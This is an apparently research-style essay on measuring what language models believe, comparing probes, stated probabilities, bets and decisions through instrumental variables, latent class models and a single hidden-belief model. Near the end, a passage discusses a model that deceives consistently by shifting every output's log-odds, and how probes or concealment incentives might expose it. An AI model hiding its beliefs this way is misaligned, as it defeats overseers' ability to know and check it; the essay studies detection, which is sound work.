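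Espinal Maya also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score some of the tasks. On the 114 tasks that all three models scored, Haiku's scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.77 but with GPT-4o-mini's at only 0.41, and Sonnet's correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that researchers should prefer instruments from the same model family. But we would also expect this pattern if the two Claude models made the same mistakes, in which case an instrument from the same family would be the worse choice.

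The correction assumes that the models' errors are independent, which fits poorly with the paper's own comparison of three models. If the errors were independent, the correlation between any two models' scores would be the product of each model's correlation with the real attribute. Haiku's reliability would then be 0.77 × 0.41 / 0.31, or 1.02. That would leave no random error to correct, so the correction should not have raised the coefficient by a quarter. This is a rough calculation from only 114 tasks, and errors may behave differently once the scores are averaged by occupation.

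GPT-4o-mini's scores could have provided a second instrument. Two valid instruments should give the same corrected slope apart from sampling error, so a clear difference would show that at least one was invalid. Agreement would be less informative, since both could share the same error with Haiku. The paper makes one comparison with an outside instrument, for an interaction term in the wage regression. Ordinary regression gave 0.048, the sibling instrument 0.041 and an instrument based on earlier capital investment 0.234. The outside instrument also addresses other sources of bias, so measurement error does not explain the whole gap, but the sibling instrument moved the estimate away from 0.234.

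### Splitting one dataset in two

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, get an instrument from data that researchers already have. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the texts at random into two groups.
2. For each text in the first group, find the most similar text in the second.
3. Score both texts with the same method, such as a language model.
4. Use the matching text's score as the instrument for the original text's score.

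Similar texts should have similar true values, and the method assumes that the errors in their scores are independent. A poor match between texts weakens the instrument but does not by itself bias the estimate in large samples.

Canen and Enamorado applied the method to a study of more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments. The original researchers had used a topic model to score how typical each speech was of women's topics, and found that speeches with higher scores got fewer reactions. Canen and Enamorado write in their introduction that the estimated effects grew by 50–100% for most outcomes, but the published coefficients are more mixed. The main effect grew by 38% for applause (from −0.100 to −0.138) and by 61% for cheerfulness, but hardly changed for reactions of any kind (from −0.066 to −0.067). The 50–100% range better fits the coefficients for how the pattern differs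 when the speaker is a woman. In a second study, on Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief, the effect of political risk was about 30% larger than in the original.

Their simulations show that the method fails when all the texts share the same noise. With a true slope of −2, 20,000 texts and a medium amount of independent noise, the typical error of the estimate was 0.68 for ordinary regression and 0.17 for the instrument. The researchers then added noise to the scoring weights, so that every text's score contained the same disturbance. The typical errors rose to 1.01 and 0.92, so the instrument was barely better than ordinary regression.

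A linear probe applies the same weights to every statement. If training has tilted its direction towards plausibility, the scores in both groups share that error, as in the failed simulation. Training two probes on separate samples would make their sampling errors independent, but not the errors that come from using truth labels for both. Canen and Enamorado also define the true score as the scoring model's average output. Their correction therefore removes random variation around a probe's average score, but it doesn't test whether that average measures belief.

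Matching is also difficult for beliefs because similar statements sometimes should have opposite readings. The nearest neighbour of "The Sun orbits the Earth" might be "The Moon orbits the Earth". Researchers could match paraphrases instead, but paraphrases are more likely to share stable sources of error, such as familiarity. Canen and Enamorado warn similarly about close matches in their parliamentary example.

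### Scores without a natural unit

A standard instrument can overstate an effect even when both errors are random and independent. Jerzak and Jessee showed this for attributes with no natural unit, such as political ideology. Researchers usually rescale such scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and interpret the slope as the effect of one standard deviation of the attribute. But the scores contain error, so their standard deviation before rescaling is larger than the attribute's.

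If the attribute has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of *σ²*, rescaling divides the scores by √(1 + *σ²*). This multiplies any slope by the same factor:

*ordinary regression: β / √(1 + σ²)*

*instrument: β √(1 + σ²)*

With an error variance of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Scale of the proxy | Ordinary regression | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A natural unit, such as probability | 0.67*β* | 1.00*β* |
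| Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | 0.82*β* | 1.22*β* |

The instrumental estimate can be corrected by multiplying it by the square root of the correlation between the two proxies. In this example, the correlation is 0.67, so the corrected estimate is 1.22 × √0.67, or about 1. This correction still assumes that the two proxies' errors are independent, and its simplest form also assumes that the errors have equal variances.

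Jerzak and Jessee use a survey of 3,059 Americans, which measured political knowledge with four questions, to illustrate the problem. They estimated how strongly knowledge predicts a sense of duty to vote. Ordinary regression, which ignores measurement error, gave 0.42, and a standard instrument gave 1.14. Their correction gave 0.62, close to the 0.67 from a model that estimated knowledge and its effect together, so ignoring the error would have been less misleading than using the standard instrument.

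A probe score, like a score for political knowledge, has arbitrary units. Suppose a researcher compares probes at two layers and rescales each set of scores to unit variance. If both probes track the same belief, but with error variances of 0.5 and 2 times the belief's own variance, standard instrumental-variable estimates will overstate the belief's effect by 22% at the first layer and 73% at the second. The noisier layer will therefore seem to have more influence on the model's behaviour. Stated probabilities have a natural unit, so they avoid this problem if the researcher doesn't rescale them.

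The same adjustment may apply to the Claude study, which recommends standardising scores before regression. If the wage regressions used standardised scores, the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.080/0.100, estimates the correlation between the proxies. The adjusted coefficient would be about 0.100 × √0.80, or 0.089. This estimate ignores the regression's control variables, but it suggests that about half of the reported increase could come from the scale.

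### Evidence placed at random

Economists also use randomised information as an instrument for people's beliefs. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) describes a study in which some American households saw a pessimistic forecast of the chance of a recession and others saw an optimistic one. The researchers then measured the households' expectations and economic plans. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) describes the logic as a chain from random assignment to the information, then to the belief, and then to the outcome.

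With two groups, the instrumental estimate is

*(difference in average outcome) / (difference in average measured belief)*

Suppose a model decides how many umbrellas a shop should order. The prompt contains a forecast that gives either a 20% or a 60% chance of rain, chosen at random. If the model's stated probability of rain averages 0.30 with the lower forecast and 0.50 with the higher one, and its orders average 40 and 50 umbrellas, the estimated effect of belief on orders is the difference in orders divided by the difference in stated probability. This is 10/0.20, or five more umbrellas for every ten percentage points of belief. Random error in the stated probabilities averages out within each group, and a constant bias cancels in the subtraction.

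Random assignment guarantees that the two groups of cases were alike beforehand, but as Vilfort and Zhang stress, it does not guarantee exclusion, because the forecast may change the orders other than through the belief about rain. The forecast may also change the proxy's error.

| Other path | In the umbrella example |
|---|---|
| Compliance | The model orders more because the prompt seems to call for it |
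| Copying | The number 60 in the forecast pulls the order towards 60 |
| Other beliefs | Rain also implies fewer shoppers |
| Certainty | The forecast makes the model more confident as well as changing its estimate |
| Tone | An alarming forecast makes every decision more cautious |
| Error in the proxy | The added text moves a probe's score directly |

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) lists a version of the first path as a confound in studies of people, who may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. The last path is a particular concern for probes because Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text could move a probe's output about as much as relevant evidence did.

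In an "active control" design, both groups get a forecast, which removes any effects the two forecasts share. The umbrella prompts could have the same length, source and tone and differ only in one number. In a "passive control" design, one group gets no forecast, so the effects of adding text remain.

Passive designs can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign, because a 50% forecast raises low beliefs and lowers high ones. Suppose half the cases move from 0.2 to 0.4 and have a true slope of 1, while the other half move from 0.8 to 0.7 and have a true slope of 3. The average belief rises by 0.05 and the average outcome falls by 0.05, so the estimate is −1 although both slopes are positive. Researchers can prevent this by accounting for whether each case started above or below the forecast. When Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed a study of firms with specifications that avoid such negative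 weights, the estimates for three outcomes shrank to between a third and two thirds of their original size.

Even a well-designed experiment gives the most weight to the beliefs that move most. Suppose one group of beliefs moves by 0.4 and has a slope of 1, while an equally large group moves by 0.1 and has a slope of 3. The estimate is (0.4 + 0.3)/0.5, or 1.4, but the average slope is 2. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six studies of people and found that the average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five, and more than twice as large in two. One explanation is that people have already learned about the things that matter to their decisions, so new information barely changes those beliefs.

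A language model does not choose what to learn in the same way, but some of its beliefs also change more easily than others. A paragraph of evidence may change its belief about tomorrow's weather but not its belief about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. Using such paragraphs as the instrument would then show how the model acts on its beliefs about the weather, but almost nothing about how it acts on its beliefs about the Solar System.

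Researchers can give the pessimistic forecast to one copy of a model and the optimistic forecast to another, whereas a person who has read one forecast cannot read the other as if they had never seen the first. With enough repeats, researchers can check whether the evidence moved the belief in the expected direction in each case, and estimate separate slopes for beliefs that move a little and those that move a lot.

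### Steering and fine-tuning as instruments

Steering and fine-tuning can also change a belief, but they violate the second condition if they also change the proxy's error. Suppose steering raises a belief by 0.1 and the true slope is 0.5, so the action changes by 0.05. If the researcher steers along the probe's direction, the probe's score may rise by 0.4 because it measures the steering itself as well as the change in belief. The estimated slope is then 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13, a quarter of the true slope.

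Steering breaks the exclusion condition if it changes the action other than through the belief. For example, if steering raises the belief by 0.1 and this raises the action by 0.05, the true slope is 0.5. If steering also makes the model more agreeable, and that adds another 0.05 to the action, the estimated slope is (0.05 + 0.05)/0.1 = 1, even with a perfect measure of belief. Fine-tuning can also break the condition, because documents written to implant a belief teach the model a style and a set of likely phrases, which can change its answers whether or not it accepts the claim.

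A method by Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, makes clear what such an intervention must leave alone. It compares data from two environments, such as a model before and after an intervention. With one predictor and variables that average zero, the estimate is

*β = [E₁(XY) − E₂(XY)] / [E₁(X²) − E₂(X²)]*

where *E₁* and *E₂* are averages in the two environments. Suppose beliefs have a variance of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, and the proxy's error has a variance of 0.5 in both. The numerator is 2*β* − *β* and the denominator is 2.5 − 1.5, so the error drops out and the result is *β*. The researcher does not need to know the size of the error.

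The method requires that the intervention not directly affect the outcome and that the proxy's errors have the same distribution in both environments. Fine-tuning could easily violate the second requirement by changing the activations that the probe reads. If the error variance were 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.8 after it, the denominator would be 2.5 − 1.8, or 0.7, and the estimate would rise to 1.43 times the true slope.

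Researchers can reduce these risks by steering along one direction and measuring the belief in another way, such as with a report. They can also steer with equal strength along random directions and check that the action does not change. This second check would detect general disruption, but not a side effect specific to the chosen direction, such as a change in agreeableness.

### What a study of belief probes would need

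As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied instrumental variables to belief probes, though an instrument would be useful in some recent work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about its location in a grid world, whether it has a key and the state of a door, then compares these estimates with its actions. The researchers also ask the model for reports, but analyse these separately and don't use them to calculate the gap. Random error in the probes could account for part of any mismatch between the estimates and the actions.

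*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that probes were more accurate than models' stated beliefs in four of five cases, and examines how far the decoded beliefs cause the models' choices in games. As a control, the researchers trained a predictor of the same type directly on the information in the prompt, which helps show that the models, not the probes, made the inferences. This control does not remove random error from the relationship between a probe's reading and an action.

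The grid world would be a good place for a first attempt. Researchers could tell the agent at random that a door is locked or unlocked, using sentences of the same length, and record whether it fetches the key. They could measure its belief with a probe and, in a separate copy of the conversation, by asking it to report the belief. The main threat to exclusion is that the word "locked" might send the agent towards the key by association. They could test for this by placing the goal on the agent's side of the door, where the lock makes no difference. If the sentence still changed how often the agent fetched the key, the sentence would be acting through something other than the belief.

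They could also vary the source of the sentence. Suppose a reliable guide moves the measured belief by 0.6 and the rate of fetching the key by 0.3, for a slope of 0.5. If an unreliable guide moves the belief by only 0.2, the rate should change by about 0.1, assuming the relationship is linear. If the rate changed by 0.3 with either guide, that would suggest the agent was responding to the words rather than to its belief.

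## Inferring one belief from many outputs

Researchers can also treat belief as a hidden variable that produces many different outputs, rather than look for one correct proxy. They can fit a statistical model of how belief produces these outputs, then judge it by how well it predicts outputs not used to fit it. Medical statisticians developed this approach for diseases that no available test detects with certainty.

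### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Suppose doctors have two imperfect tests for tuberculosis and no way to know for sure who has it. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that the doctors can still estimate how often each test is wrong. They need to give both tests to people in two populations where the disease is not equally common, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations.

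The method works because there are as many observed quantities as unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests sort a population into four groups. The groups' frequencies add up to 1, so only three can vary freely, and two populations provide six. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. Three tests in one population also work, since they sort people into eight groups, which provide seven free frequencies for six error rates and one disease share. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the counts for other designs.

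| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. In a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the first test missed 3.0% and the second 3.3%. The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped. Researchers rule it out by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

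A year earlier, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had shown how to estimate the error rates of individual observers, such as five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure alternates between two calculations:

1. Guess each patient's true state, for example from the majority opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each observer's error rates.
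3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true state for each patient, so that more accurate observers count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

To apply these methods to belief, a researcher would replace the patients with statements and the tests with a probe, a report and a bet. The two populations could be a set of statements the model mostly accepts and a set it mostly rejects. Each test's error rates would have to be the same in both sets, which is doubtful if, say, the probe makes more mistakes on statements that sound absurd.

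### When the tests share errors

This counting assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although both tests in their own example were skin tests.

A simplified case shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. Suppose a model believes half of a set of statements, and each proxy makes mistakes equally often in both directions. If proxies 1 and 2 are right on shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the statements and their errors are independent, the share on which they agree, *a₁₂*, satisfies

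*2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)*

With three proxies, a researcher can combine the three equations of this kind to get each proxy's accuracy from the agreement rates alone:

*(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)*

Suppose a report, a bet and a probe are each right 80% of the time, and the probe's errors are independent of the other two's. The probe then agrees with each of them on 68% of statements. The report and the bet share some errors, so they may agree with each other more often.

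| Agreement between report and bet | Estimated accuracy of the report and the bet | Estimated accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100% | 68% |

The shared errors make the report and the bet look better than they are and the probe look worse. The latent class model fits the data perfectly in every row because it has as many unknowns as free frequencies, so a good fit can't reveal the shared errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the general formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

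A fourth test leaves six spare frequencies for checking the fit, but the check is unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets in which two of four tests shared errors among the sick. The standard checks detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified the right pair of tests in only 10% to 12% and wrongly flagged the other two in 50% to 65%. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) found that with few tests, the data may not distinguish between models with different assumptions about shared errors, even though a wrong assumption biases the estimates.

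In medicine, knowing the true state in even a small percentage of cases solves much of this problem. It makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of errors, according to a summary of later work by Albert and Dodd from the US National Institutes of Health. Belief researchers have no such cases, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. Researchers make the second mistake when they score a probe against factual truth, as if the model believed whatever is true.

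Errors can also cluster because the true state is a matter of degree. Walter and Irwig point out that borderline patients are hard for every test to classify, so unrelated tests will tend to fail on the same people. The same would happen with statements that a model half believes. Representing belief as a hidden variable that can take any value between 0 and 1 avoids this source of shared error.

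### One degree of belief behind sixteen outputs

Smolin and Wilder built such a model in September 2026. For each case, they assume that the language model has a single degree of belief, *z*, that some event is true. They do not observe *z*, but it sets the chances of every output, and the outputs are otherwise independent of one another. For a yes-or-no decision *j*,

*logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)*

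where logit(*z*) is the log-odds of *z*, and *βⱼ* must be positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*, and *βⱼ* measures how sharply it switches. If this threshold is 0.2 and *βⱼ* is 2, the model says yes about 17% of the time when its belief is 0.1 and 75% of the time when its belief is 0.3.

When a prompt asks for a probability, the stated probability follows a beta distribution with mean *z*, and *φ* controls how closely answers cluster around that mean. For example, if *z* = 0.3 and *φ* = 20, stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1. This equation fixes the scale of *z* by assuming that stated probabilities match the model's belief on average. A similar logit equation covers answers on a five-point scale.

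The equations are deliberately simple because a very flexible model would fit even a language model that behaved at random, since one number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of sixteen answers. The equations require each action to become steadily more likely as *z* rises, so the data can contradict the theory. This requirement also builds in the monotonicity condition from the study of medical reports and diagnoses by Yamin and colleagues.

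Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | What the model sees | Uncertain event |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney screening | A patient's profile from a US health survey | The patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | What one player could know partway through a game | A particular player is a werewolf |
| Social science | The materials for two conditions of a survey experiment | The average outcome is higher in condition A |

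For each case, they collected 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 specified a probability threshold, the odds of a bet or how much worse one mistake is than another, with four versions of each. The versions matched across the three types. For example, an instruction to act at a probability of 10% or more corresponds to a bet that gains nine points or loses one, and to a missed case being nine times as bad as a false alarm.

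After estimating the equations on one set of cases, they inferred *z* for each new case from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values, and by *R²*, the share of variance explained. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R²* was between 60% and 90%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions still rose with *z*, but only loosely. The strongest models came close to following a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold.

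A more demanding test required predictions about kinds of prompts that the equations had never covered. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate parameters for each decision with

*logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]*

where *τ* is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then fit *α* and *β* on, say, bets and stated thresholds and predict decisions about costs, or fit them in two domains and predict the third. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and *R²* was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the framing and the domain were new. The results were weaker for Werewolf when they inferred *z* only from the probability judgements. Less capable models lost much more accuracy in these transfers, so their outputs may follow a common variable within a setting without using it the same way elsewhere.

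Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden dimension and a more flexible curve between *z* and each output. The predictions hardly changed in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain, so a second dimension isn't needed to explain the outputs. But an influence that moves all 16 outputs together would already be part of *z*, so adding a dimension would not reveal it.

For the best models, inferring *z* from the stated numerical probability alone kept over 90% of the predictive performance achieved by using all the other outputs. For example, if concordance were 0.90 with all the other outputs and 0.87 with the stated probability, the ratio of their improvements over chance (0.5) would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer proxy.

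Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions contain information about the true outcome that *z* lacks, which is the sufficiency condition that Yamin and colleagues tested. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5%, measured relative to how common the outcome was. Combining 16 outputs removes much of the random error that could make a single report fail this check. The check was also easier to pass because the estimate of *z* used every output, including the decision being tested.

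### Whose belief it is

A belief might belong to a language model's weights, which are the same in every conversation, or to a single conversation. To compare these possibilities, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability.

Answers that followed the same reasoning resembled each other. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. In a second experiment, all 16 outputs were collected after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Outputs that followed the same piece predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than they predicted outputs that followed a different piece. Predictions across different pieces still worked to some extent, so conversations with the same model seem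 to share part of a belief and develop part of it separately.

If a belief belongs to the model's weights, differences between conversations are measurement error and a researcher should average over them, but if it belongs to a conversation, averaging would erase real differences in belief.

### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, offers a philosophical case for judging a proxy by how well it predicts a model's behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder cite a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

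The lack of ground truth is less of a problem if interpretationism is right. On this view, a model has a belief because attributing that belief to it successfully predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact behind its whole pattern of behaviour for researchers to miss. Any single proxy can still be wrong. If a model's stated probability of kidney disease is 5% but all 13 of its decisions fit a probability of 30%, an interpretationist can conclude that the 5% figure misstates the model's belief.

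The view does not imply that every model has beliefs, since the weaker models in the study could have passed the test but did not. But it leaves open how accurate the predictions must be, and over what range of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* notes that interpretationists and some dispositionalists, who identify belief with tendencies to act, agree that belief depends on how an agent would behave across many situations. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about one yes-or-no question and leave longer tasks to future work.

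A model can also fit their main equations without being rational. A model told to screen patients at a probability of 5% would fit just as well if it screened them only above 50%, because the equations estimate its threshold from its choices. The tests on new framings come closer to the philosophical definition because they use the threshold in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder do not commit to interpretationism, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

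### What else the hidden variable could be

The hidden variable may measure only the strength of the evidence in the prompt. All the kidney prompts about a given patient contained the same 12 facts, including age, diabetes and blood pressure. Suppose a language model had 16 unrelated rules, one for each type of question, and each rule made a yes more likely for patients with more risk factors. The model's outputs would rise and fall together, and the method would find a single variable behind them, even though the model never formed an overall judgement that the patient was ill.

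The transfer between domains makes a crude version of this less likely, because the rules would have to weigh accusations in a game on the same scale as risk factors in a patient. The branching experiment is also some evidence against it, because the patient's profile was identical in every branch and so cannot explain why answers clustered by branch. But the reasoning in each branch became part of the prompt for the next question, so later answers may have followed its wording. If that reasoning ends by calling the disease unlikely, a low probability is the natural continuation whether or not the model holds a belief.

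The outputs may also share errors. All 16 were text, and the prompts asked the model to give its reasoning before each answer. In the kidney prompts, screening the patient or accepting the bet was always option A. *αⱼ* would absorb a constant preference for the first option, but a preference that grew stronger in confusing cases would raise all 13 decisions together in those cases, and the method would attribute that increase to belief. As in the example with the report and the bet, the shared errors would make the outputs look like better measures than they are.

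Deception is hardest to rule out. Suppose a model lowers the log-odds of every belief by 2 before it answers or acts. If it believed a claim with probability 0.6, all 16 outputs would reflect a probability of 0.17. The outputs would be as consistent as an honest model's, and *z* would be 0.17. A second dimension would not help, since nothing in the outputs would show that the belief was 0.6.

An interpretationist can answer that a deceiver has a reason to deceive and will act on its real belief somewhere. A Werewolf player who protects a partner in public will still use their knowledge of who the partner is when choosing a victim at night. Researchers would then need to observe the model when it has nothing to gain from pretending. If it kept up the pretence everywhere, an interpretationist would say that it really held the belief it was pretending to hold. For anyone who thinks of belief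 as an internal representation, this is a reason to look inside the model.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate aspects of the question. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence cannot establish belief without behavioural evidence.

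Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Michael Bratman described acceptance as treating a proposition as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. An accepted proposition could also meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because it guides action, fits with other accepted propositions and can occur in any subject. To tell the two attitudes apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the agent does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to do this, and think that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project.

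They compare this to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. Researchers studying weakly electric fish first used electrical signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that broad signals mostly served communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, someone who has not studied how a model behaves when it believes something may not know which activations to compare.

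The argument is persuasive about what gives a probe's output its meaning. A direction in activation space does not by itself show what it represents, so researchers need some evidence of how the model uses it before they call it belief instead of acceptance or common opinion. Steering experiments already supply a little of this evidence, though usually in only one type of situation. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is valuable, and their argument does not show that behaviour is enough, since a model that deceived consistently would pass a purely behavioural test.

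Smolin and Wilder's data are relevant to the distinction between belief and acceptance, although they did not design the study for it. In their prompts, missing a case ranged from 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a model accepted propositions more readily when the stakes made it convenient, its fitted thresholds should have departed from the instructed ones as this ratio changed. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had fitted thresholds that stayed closest to the instructed ones. This favours belief, at least for stakes that exist only in a prompt.

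### A probe as one more indicator

The obvious next step is to add a probe to the 16 outputs. Its score could have an equation of its own,

*score = c + k logit(z) + error*

and researchers could test whether the outputs predict the score and whether the score predicts the outputs. They should train the probe on other material and leave it unchanged, because a probe trained to predict *z* would agree with the outputs by construction. They should also read it before the model sees the question, while it has only the case in front of it.

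A good fit would be weak support, since evidence in the prompt could also affect the probe's output. Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more informative.

| Possible explanation | What to change | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden variable is only the strength of the evidence | Steer along the probe's direction without changing the case | The 16 outputs stay the same |
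| The outputs share errors from the text format | Reorder the options or change the form of the answer | The outputs move together and the probe does not |
| The model is deceiving consistently | Add a reason to conceal the belief | The outputs move together and the probe does not |

For the last test, the reason to conceal has to appear in the prompt before the point where the probe is read, or it could not affect the reading. It must also leave the evidence about the case unchanged. Even then, an unchanged reading is ambiguous, because the probe could be tracking factual truth rather than the model's belief. Cases where the model is sincerely mistaken would help to distinguish the two.

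One probe among 16 text outputs would also have little influence on the estimate of *z*. If it disagreed with them, the fitted model would usually treat the disagreement as noise in the probe, as in the table of shared errors. Two probes could do more. Suppose two text outputs, on the same scale, both equal belief plus an error that they share, plus independent noise. Two probes follow belief on scales of their own, with errors unrelated to each other and to the text. The variance of belief is then

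*Var(B) = Cov(text, probe 1) × Cov(text, probe 2) / Cov(probe 1, probe 2)*

If the covariances on the right are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, belief has a variance of 0.5. If the two text outputs have a covariance of 0.9 with each other, 0.5 of that comes from belief and the remaining 0.4 comes from the error they share.

This calculation depends on the choice of probes as much as the earlier ones depended on the choice of tests. If 0.15 of the covariance between the probes came from plausibility, the denominator should be 0.25, which would give belief a variance of 0.8 and the shared text error a variance of only 0.1. Two probes trained on the same truth labels would therefore overstate the shared text error. Probes trained on different labels and taken from different layers would be safer, but nobody can confirm from these data that their errors are unrelated.

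As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated a single hidden belief from probes, reports and choices together. Smolin and Wilder do not use activations and present their method as a complement to work that does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares probes and stated beliefs with the true state of each game, not with a common estimate of what the model believes. Probes were more accurate than stated beliefs except in a word game called Chameleon, where the model's statements about the secret word were more accurate.

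*The belief-action gap in language model agents* comes closest. The researchers used probes trained on the actual state of the grid to decode gpt-oss-20b's beliefs, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They defined the gap as the expected value the model lost by choosing its move instead of the best one given the decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, which they interpret as greater consistency between belief and action.

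The decoded beliefs also became much vaguer after reasoning. On states left out of training, the probe's best guess of the agent's location was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Vagueness alone can shrink the gap. When a decoded belief is spread over many locations, the available moves tend to have similar expected values, so a poor choice appears less bad. The estimated values were also uncertain. They predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A joint model that included the agent's reports could help show how much of the vagueness came from the agent's belief and how much from the probe.
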